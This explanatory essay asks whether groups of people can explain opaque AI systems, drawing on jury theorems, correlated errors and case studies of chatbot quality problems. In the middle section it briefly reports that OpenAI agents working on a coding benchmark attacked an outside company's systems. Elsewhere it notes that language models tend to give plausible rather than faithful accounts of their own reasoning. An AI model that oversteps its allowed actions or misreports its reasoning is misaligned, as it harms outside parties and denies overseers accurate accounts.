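# Can groups of people help explain the decisions of opaque AI systems?

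## What it means to explain an AI decision

To explain an AI decision is to say why a system gave the output it did, such as why a chatbot answered a question wrongly or why a bank's software turned down a loan. For ordinary software, this explanation usually already exists, because a programmer wrote the rule that the program follows. Developers instead train modern AI systems on examples. This produces a program, called a model, that often works very well even though nobody has written down the rules it follows.

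An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when people can see its inputs and outputs but even its developers cannot read off the reasons for a particular output. Most attempts to explain such systems are technical and study the model's internal parts. But a model may also have millions of users, and its decisions affect other people and concern subjects that specialists know well. Whether these groups can help explain an opaque system depends a good deal on what kind of explanation people want.

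### How training makes a model opaque

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed instructions for combining them with an input. A bank's model for scoring loan applications, for example, receives each application as numbers, such as years at the current address and missed payments. A neuron, a single unit inside the model, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the results. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. If the weights are −0.5 for years at the address and 0.8 for missed payments, the sum for an applicant with one year at the address and two missed payments is −0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.1. This result is an activation, a number that the model computes while processing one input. The model uses the same weights for every applicant, but its activations depend on the application. In a large model, thousands of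 neurons pass their activations to thousands more in the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a score.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random. The training program then runs a past application through the model, compares the score with what really happened (did the borrower repay?) and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

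new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.78. The program repeats this for every weight over very many examples. Developers train chatbots on text with the same procedure, to predict the next fragment of a word. Later, they use a score called the reward signal to make some replies more likely than others.

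Training of this kind reduces error, whether or not people can understand the resulting model. If a set of weights that no person could follow predicts repayment slightly better than a simple rule does, training favours the weights. Developers choose the general architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and puts up the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work", Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it uses certain words over others.

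People who have all of a model's weights can retrace any answer exactly, multiplication by multiplication, without knowing what the numbers stand for. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years, but the bigger problem is missing labels. In the loan example, the weight of 0.8 meant something because its input was labeled "missed payments". Deeper in the model, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which have no labels. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) compares this to biology, where scientists have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

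Researchers disagree about how well they understand AI models. In September 2026 VandeHei and Allen, in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that every leading AI laboratory had a team working out what its own models were doing. A month later the philosopher Claus Beisbart, in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that computing specialists still have trouble working out why a particular input leads an AI system to a particular output. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful, and claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and other specialists quickly disputed it. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026),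 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the top models' workings that anyone understands below 0.01%. There is no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as meaning "very little". The two claims are also closer than they look, since a person could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combined to produce one answer. Cammarata concedes that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

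### Where the opacity comes from, and who could lift it

The term "black box" covers several obstacles to understanding a system, and each puts outsiders in a different position. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, observers' lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine learning itself, together with the scale at which it runs.

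Secrecy is a human choice, so outsiders could in principle overcome it completely. A court can order disclosure, and a company can publish its weights. Henry points out that a chatbot is a true black box only to someone who can just send it text and read the reply, since whoever holds the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Without disclosure, outsiders can still test the system's responses and share their findings, but they cannot check whether a finding about a public model also holds for a secret one. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) says that no outsider knows whether the techniques behind Goodfire's results apply to laboratory models with unpublished designs, but expects some of them to transfer.

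Teaching can overcome a lack of skill, which is less of a barrier for groups than for individuals. A rejected applicant will not learn statistics in an afternoon, but a group of a hundred applicants needs only a few members who know some, as long as they can explain what they find to the others.

Disclosure and education cannot be enough to overcome the scale and form of the computation, because a developer's own staff have full access and all the relevant training and still cannot explain it. Even records in plain English can be too extensive for people to analyse by themselves. In July 2026, software agents from OpenAI, set to solve a coding benchmark, attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, but VandeHei and Allen report that there was so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable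 AI agents". Extra people help only if the work can be split into pieces that one person can handle and somebody can combine the results. This is often feasible for records of behaviour, but for the inside of a model it depends on whether the parts make sense one at a time, which Cammarata and the sceptics disagree about.

### Four questions in one "why"

Suppose a nurse, Ana, asks a bank for an €8,000 loan. The bank's model scores her application 52 out of 100, and the bank refuses any application below 60. When Ana asks why she was refused, she might mean at least four things.

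One is which part of the application made the difference. Testers could find out by resubmitting it with one entry changed each time. They raise Ana's income by a third, and the score stays at 52. They change the time at her current address from eight months to three years, and the score rises to 64. They try the same changes on 2,000 other applications and see the same pattern. Less than a year at an address lowers the score by about 12 points, and income hardly matters above a certain level. This is a behavioural explanation, an account of which outputs follow from which inputs across many cases, and it requires no access to the inside of the model. Developers may not have such an explanation ready either. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict how a general-purpose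 model will perform in real use.

A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produced the output. Engineers with access to the model's weights might find a feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations that tracks some property of the input. This feature's value rises when an applicant has recently moved, taken out a new phone contract or started with a new employer. When the engineers lower the feature to its average level while the model processes Ana's application, and change nothing else, her score rises to 63. So the model combines several signs of recent change into one quantity and subtracts points for it.

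Neither finding explains how the model came to be that way. A causal-history explanation traces the decision back to the training data, the rewards or the surrounding software. Perhaps the bank trained its model on loans from years in which a large factory closed near three of its branches. Many workers who had moved there for the jobs could not repay, so recent moves were correlated with default in the records. The history also includes a manager's choice of 60 as the cut-off. At a cut-off of 50, Ana would have received the loan with the same score from the same model.

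Ana may care most about whether the bank had good reason to refuse her. An answer to that question is a justification, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on how the computer reached its decision. Ana moved to take up a permanent hospital post, which is a reason to expect steady income. People have to argue about whether recent moves still predict default now that the factory is long gone, and whether a bank should count them at all when doing so hurts new immigrants most.

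A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The testers' pattern fits the mechanism that the engineers found, but it fits a simpler one equally well, in which the penalty comes directly from the address entry alone. If the bank responds to complaints by blanking out the address entry, the simpler model stops penalising people who have moved, but the model in the story still penalises them through phone contracts and employers. Knowing the mechanism does not reveal how it arose, since a clerk's habit of mistyping dates could have produced the same weights as a factory closure. And even if the factory closure did produce the weights, that does not establish that the effect touched Ana's application.

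Whether a decision was justified is a separate question from the others. Ana might have large debts that the application left out, so that refusing her was sensible even though the model did so for a poor reason. Or the engineers might describe the computation perfectly and, in doing so, show that the bank cannot defend it. Amodei observes that opacity legally blocks the use of AI models in some mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. The usefulness of such a requirement depends on which question the explanation has to answer. The behavioural answer is very useful to someone who plans to reapply, but not much help to an appeals panel deciding whether the rule was fair.

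### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of the factual answers can be wrong, and a wrong one may sound more convincing than the truth. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). Suppose a loan officer tells Ana that her income was too low. This explanation is plausible because most people have heard of loans being refused for that reason, but it is unfaithful because the decision did not change when the testers raised the income. Telling her that she was refused because she has a new phone contract would be closer to the truth, but most people would find it absurd.

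Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may do more harm than none. The risk grows when the system writes its own explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a tendency in language models to explain themselves in ways that are more plausible than faithful, and attributes it to how developers train them. People do something similar. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists persuasion and self-justification among the human uses of explanation, along with learning, teaching and assigning blame.

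Technical tools don't automatically protect against explanations that are plausible but false. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found a response using the standard statistical methods of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in the study of AI, where several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These networks do compute something, but they haven't been trained, so any explanation based on concepts they have learned must be false. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

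Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches a model's reasoning. This is their most awkward claim for anyone who hopes to enlist the public. They reason that people cannot judge faithfulness because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

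The argument holds for people who rate explanations by impression, but not for people who test them. An explanation that names the address as decisive implies that changing the address will change the score, and anyone who can submit applications can check that. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such tests. In an erasure test, researchers delete the parts of the input that an explanation calls important and see whether the output changes. In forward simulation, people see only the input and the explanation and have to predict what the model will do. Failing such tests is strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them doesn't prove it faithful, because different computations can give the same results in every case tested, as the two rival mechanisms in Ana's case show. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will ever be faithful for all inputs, because every explanation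 simplifies, and they want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which cases. In Ana's case, the address rule might be accurate for tenants but not for homeowners.

### Three ways for a group to contribute

Saying that "a crowd" explained something leaves out how the members' contributions were combined. Suppose 300 people whom the bank has refused decide to investigate.

They could each write down, without conferring, which entry in the application they think counted most, and then take a vote. This is called aggregation, which means combining separate judgments into one by a rule such as voting or averaging, without discussion. It is quick and takes little effort. But it can only draw on what the members already know or assume, so if nearly all of them assume that banks care most about income, the vote will reflect that assumption.

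They could also divide the labour. Each member provides the details of one application and the bank's answer, and some resubmit their applications with one entry changed. A member who knows statistics looks for patterns across the records, while a former employee of the bank recalls which years the training data came from. Members make different kinds of contributions, and nobody votes. The address pattern may become visible only when the records are combined. This arrangement needs a common format for the records and someone to assemble them, and a mistake by the assembler can spoil everyone else's work.

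Deliberation means exchanging information and arguments before reaching a view. For example, someone at the meeting proposes that the model penalises tenants. A tenant who got a loan objects and mentions having lived in the same flat for nine years, which suggests a better hypothesis and a way to test it. Deliberation also suits questions of justification, because members have to weigh reasons rather than estimate a hidden quantity. Its drawback is that people's opinions are no longer independent once they have talked to each other. If one confident speaker persuades 200 others, their votes add little information to the speaker's own, and the mathematical case for trusting a majority depends largely on voters not copying one another.

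## When pooling many judgments gives the right answer

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a jury's reliability depends on its size. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters decide. It assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

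Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. Among three voters, the majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8% in total. For 101 voters, the same kind of sum runs over every result with at least 51 correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The result is so high because, on average, about 61 of the 101 voters will be right, and chance usually moves that number by only about five. The number would have to fall by ten or more for the majority to be wrong.

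The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) points out that at exactly 50%, the votes carry no information about the answer. So before trusting a large majority, you need some reason to think the voters do better than chance on this kind of question.

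When there are more than two options, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one, so a large group can succeed even if most of its members are wrong. But differences in skill can make a group less accurate than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

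### Correlated errors

Voters can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Two people who have never met may have read the same misleading report or learned the same way of classifying things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings, such as a noisy room, as common causes of error. A secret ballot stops people from copying but does not remove these causes.

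Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone errs on exactly the same questions. If n votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks only the second term in the brackets. An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m, so we can ask which m would give the same variance as the correlated group. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective size of the group:

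effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. The first 100 people already have an effective size of 9.2, so the other 900 add less than one independent vote between them. No group with this correlation can have an effective size above 1/r = 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. According to the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, ten similar expert forecasters may provide as much information as two or three independent ones.

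Effective size measures how closely the share of votes settles around its average, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is wrong. Aksu separates two cases. If shared influences make everybody less reliable but never worse than chance, the majority of a large enough group is still almost always right. But when some circumstances mislead most people at once, the majority gets those questions wrong however large the group is. Averages of numerical estimates behave in much the same way. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging removes the evaluators' random noise but leaves the bias they share.

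Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in AI models acting as judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.2. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate, but the models' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model 71.8%. Two methods more sophisticated than majority voting closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four data sets Kohli tried. A third, which weights the judges by how their errors correlate, closed about 21% on one data set but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

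People did better, but across three data sets, ten human labels were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison is rough because the answer key came from the same pool of people. Under the formula, with a correlation of 0.39, no number of extra judges could raise the effective size above 2.6, but halving the correlation would raise the effective size of the original nine to 3.5. Someone assembling a crowd would therefore do better to look for people who make different mistakes than to look for more people.

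Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the judges are right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. If the simulated influences behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, this happens about once in 66 questions. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell these cases from those in which all 14 are right.

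Letting people see each other's answers can raise the correlation further. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that this can make the crowd perform worse.

### Page's identity: crowd error and diversity

Many questions about a model have a number for an answer, such as how many points a bank's scoring model takes off for a recent move. For averages of such estimates, the social scientist Scott Page uses an exact identity:

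crowd error = average error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. Average error is the mean squared distance between each person's guess and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the average guess.

A short time at her address lowered the score of Ana, the nurse whose loan application failed, by about 12 points. Suppose four people guess 4, 8, 10 and 18. Their average is 10, so the crowd error is (10 − 12)² = 4. The individual squared errors are 64, 16, 4 and 36, with a mean of 30. The squared distances from the average guess are 36, 4, 0 and 64, and their mean, the diversity, is 26. The difference is 30 − 26 = 4, which matches the identity. If all four people instead assume that an address hardly matters and guess 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean squared error is 81.5 and the diversity is only 0.5. The crowd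 error is then 81, because there is almost no disagreement to offset their shared mistake.

Since diversity is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. Diversity helps when people are wrong in different directions, but someone who is wildly wrong can increase diversity without improving the average guess. Suppose a fifth person joins the first group and guesses 60. Diversity rises from 26 to 420.8, but average error rises from 30 to 484.8, so crowd error rises from 4 to 64. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more diverse of two groups is sure to be more accurate only if both have the same average error, and that added diversity can often raise this error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also objects that ability and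 diversity play asymmetric roles in the identity.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote can fail even when some members of the group know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg but are outvoted. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't help here, because both sides are about equally confident.

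Their remedy is to ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the World Economic Forum interview *Is there really wisdom in the crowd?*, McCoy reports that 33% of respondents said no to the Philadelphia question, while the group had predicted only 23%. So "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

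An example with two possible worlds shows why this works. In the real world, 60% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In the other, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people think so. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, which suggests that they live in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others don't, and their predictions reflect this.

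Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. In the art questions, everyone knows that most artworks are cheap, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once per person. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method corrected for this by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

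The method depends on people having some idea of how others will answer. On the general knowledge questions, most predictions were close to an even split, and the method reduced errors by only 14%, compared with 48% on state capitals. Prelec and colleagues also acknowledge that when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

Both limits matter when a group is asked how a model works. Suppose 300 rejected loan applicants say which entry hurt them most. Sixty choose the address, although the group expected only thirty to. If the sixty have compared their letters from the bank, the method has found knowledge that a majority vote would have missed. But a false rumour about addresses that had spread further than people realised would produce the same figures.

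### Recognising a dog and guessing a cause

Asking whether a photograph shows a dog comes close to meeting Condorcet's conditions. There are two possible answers, and the evidence is in the picture. Most people are right far more than half the time, and many of their errors, such as pressing the wrong key or looking too quickly, are independent of other people's. If each person is right 90% of the time and all errors are independent, a majority of five people is right about 99% of the time. A photograph of a wolf could mislead most people, but such pictures are rare in an ordinary collection. These votes are useful for detecting a model's mistakes, and analysts can improve on a simple count by using Bayes' rule to account for each rater's reliability.

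Suppose a model has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, and we ask the same people why. There are many possible causes, and the real one may not be the most popular answer or even occur to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that highly specific truths are hard to recognise, and the cause of a model's mistake may be very specific. People's errors are also not independent, because everyone is looking at the same cat and the same label. Since people recognise dogs by their muzzles and ears, they will tend to search the picture for a dog-like muzzle or ears, even if the model responded to something else.

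Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, contrast jurors who each have a separate, independent piece of evidence with jurors who all interpret the same body of evidence. Condorcet's theorem holds for the first kind of jury, but in the second, adding jurors only brings the majority closer to the best possible interpretation of the shared evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that interpretation may be wrong, and a jury of a million would then be wrong too.

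For example, suppose the shared evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each juror has a 60% chance of interpreting it correctly. With 101 jurors, the majority interprets the evidence correctly 98% of the time. The probability that the majority reaches the truth is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 79%. The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading but the majority misinterprets it and so reaches the truth anyway. As the jury grows, this probability approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

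### Why opinions cannot contain more than the evidence

The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, extends this limit to every way of combining opinions, including averaging and discussion. Let M be the model's internal mechanism, O the input-output pairs people have observed, and V all of their opinions. The mutual information I(M; V) is how much knowing V reduces uncertainty about M, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

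There are two ways to add up the information that O and V together give about M:

I(M; O, V) = I(M; O) + I(M; V | O)

I(M; O, V) = I(M; V) + I(M; O | V)

The first line counts the outputs and then whatever the opinions add for someone who already has the outputs. The second line does this in the opposite order. Now assume that people's opinions depend on the mechanism only through the outputs. Someone who has the outputs then learns nothing more about the mechanism by hearing the opinions, so I(M; V | O) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I(M; O | V) is at least 0. Setting the two lines equal therefore gives

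I(M; V) ≤ I(M; O)

The opinions cannot contain more information about the mechanism than the outputs do, however many people there are and however clever they are. Aksu likewise concludes that a series of checks that all use the same evidence can never lead to a better decision than the best one based directly on that evidence. Several people may still help in getting closer to that best decision, since a single reader could easily miss a pattern in the outputs.

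As an extreme case, suppose one image model recognises dogs by the shape of the muzzle and another by green grass. In a test set of 500 photographs, every dog is on a lawn and every cat is indoors, so both models label all of them correctly. Somebody tosses a coin to choose one of the models, shows its 500 answers to 10,000 people and asks how it recognises dogs. Perhaps 95% of them say that it looks for a muzzle. They would have said the same about the other model, because its answers were identical. The answers contain no information about which model was chosen, so the vote doesn't either, and over many coin tosses the majority would be right half the time.

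### Two ways round the limit

Given the inequality, people can find out more only by testing more varied inputs, which enlarges O, or by bringing knowledge of the mechanism that didn't come from its outputs.

In the example, one photograph of a dog on a sofa is enough to tell the two models apart. The muzzle model labels it a dog and the grass model does not, so testing it supplies the whole missing bit, which 10,000 voters could not. A large group is well placed to find such inputs because its members own different dogs and take pictures in different places. If a thousand people each test their own photograph, they are like Dietrich and List's jurors with separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference as adding information rather than adding interpretations of it.

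The tests have to differ in ways that could affect the model's output, though. A thousand photographs of dogs in parks would repeat nearly the same test, much as correlated voters repeat nearly the same vote. A shared fault could also undermine all the tests. If an app crops every photograph tightly around the animal before passing it to the model, users may never discover that the background affects the output.

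When a proposed explanation can be tested, checking it usually takes much less work than voting on it. Aksu considers an answer that has a 55% chance of being right, and a check that passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After five independent passes, the chance that the answer is wrong is below one in a thousand. Voters who are each right 55% of the time would need about 1,400 votes to reach the same reliability by majority. Each of the five checks must bring new evidence, so repeating the same test on the same photograph, for example, would add nothing.

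Some differences between programs never show up in their outputs. One program might multiply a number by two while another adds the number to itself. Both give the same result for every input, so people can tell them apart only by looking inside or knowing how they were written.

Knowledge of that kind breaks the inequality's assumption that people's opinions depend on the mechanism only through the outputs. Suppose one of the 10,000 people helped collect the training photographs and remembers that the dogs came from a dog-walking website and the other animals from furniture catalogues. A model trained on these pictures could succeed by detecting grass. If she thinks a grass model is six times as likely as a muzzle model to have been trained on such a collection, her odds for grass rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86%, even though the 500 outputs have not changed. Knowing which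 websites the text came from similarly helped people explain glitch tokens, odd strings of text that made chatbots misbehave.

General assumptions about how machines work are much less useful here. The belief that a model recognises dogs the way people do is evidence about that model only to the extent that models tend to work that way. If 10,000 people hold this belief, they do not provide 10,000 pieces of evidence for it.

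A majority vote would lose the collector's knowledge, since she has one vote in 10,000. The surprisingly popular method would probably miss it too, because one extra vote for grass is too few to stand out against the group's predictions. Asking people for their reasons as well as their answers is better. Others can then check what she remembers against the records of the collection, and test her explanation by showing the system a dog on a sofa.

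## How users notice and diagnose strange chatbot behaviour

Millions of people use chatbots for purposes that no developer would think to test, so users are often the first to see one behave oddly. Explaining the behaviour is harder, because someone has to think of the right cause and find evidence that rules out other causes, and much of that evidence may be on a company's servers. Between 2023 and 2026, users and forum readers helped investigate several well-documented cases, with mixed success.

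### OpenAI's goblins

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it talked to them in an oddly familiar way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), these complaints led staff to check the model for specific verbal habits, but it was a safety researcher at OpenAI who asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin", having come across a few uses of those words. Staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

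The numbers did not look alarming at first. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed many more creatures, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for it, and one option, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses lets us compare the rates:

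(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

This narrowed the search but left several possible causes. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The personality's hidden instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world might also have been enough by themselves. To find out whether training had played a part, OpenAI compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests could not explain the difference, since both kinds of output were for the same task.

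The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but goblins also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become examples for further training, and the model then produces goblins more readily everywhere. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

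OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but its goblin rate went up again because its training had started before anyone found the cause. An outsider who saw only the earlier drop could reasonably have blamed the personality's instructions. This time, employees testing the model noticed the rise straight away. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It does not describe the most direct test of its explanation, which would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. But the comparison within tasks and the parallel rise during training make that explanation much more likely than the alternatives.

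Users could have made part of this diagnosis by asking the same questions under several personalities and counting the mentions of goblins. But the reward scores and training examples were on OpenAI's servers. Many different training histories could have led the model to mention goblins this often, so by the data-processing argument, no number of users could have identified the actual one by comparing replies.

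### Complaints about Claude

Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. A general decline in quality is harder to detect, because even a chatbot that is working well gives some bad answers and draws some complaints. Anthropic has twice published an account of such a decline in its chatbot, Claude.

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and investigated only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problems to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A faulty configuration sometimes gave a high probability to words that rarely belonged in the answer, so Thai or Chinese characters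 could appear in a reply to an English question. The third bug was in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the hardware, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration.

The routing bug was hard to see because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose that 5% of normal answers are bad and that the wrong server doubles this to 10%. The overall rate then rises only from 5% to 5.04%. Staff would have to grade about 2.4 million answers from before the change and as many from after it for this difference to reach two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference). But the bug affected some users more than others, because if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the follow-up requests probably did too. For someone who always got the wrong server, the rate of bad answers would double, and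 about 220 answers from each period would be enough to reach the same threshold.

On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Others saw nothing unusual, so the reports contradicted one another.

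Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback. Users therefore had evidence that the company lacked. The most useful reports were specific. Almost any fault, or none, could lead a user to complain that Claude seems less clever, but very few faults put Thai characters in an English sentence. Engineers noticed that complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the compiler fault, and undid the change for that model as well. Users could not have made this connection, because they did not know what Anthropic had changed or when.

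Much the same thing happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, blames three changes to the software around the model:

| Dates | What changed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten waiting times | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After an idle hour, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, not just once | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
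| 16 to 20 April | New instructions asked for at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in final replies | Worse code, and a 3% drop in one test |

The changes started at different times and affected different users, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, and finding its root cause took more than a week. To find the harmful instruction, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a wider range of tests than before. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" with making the fixes possible.

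Users had also proposed causes of their own. The best-documented complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 uses of tools such as file searches, and reported on 2 April that the February updates had made Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. In another discussion of one of his posts, a user blamed a "model regression", meaning that the newer model was worse. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), much of the speculation was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing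 power for its next models.

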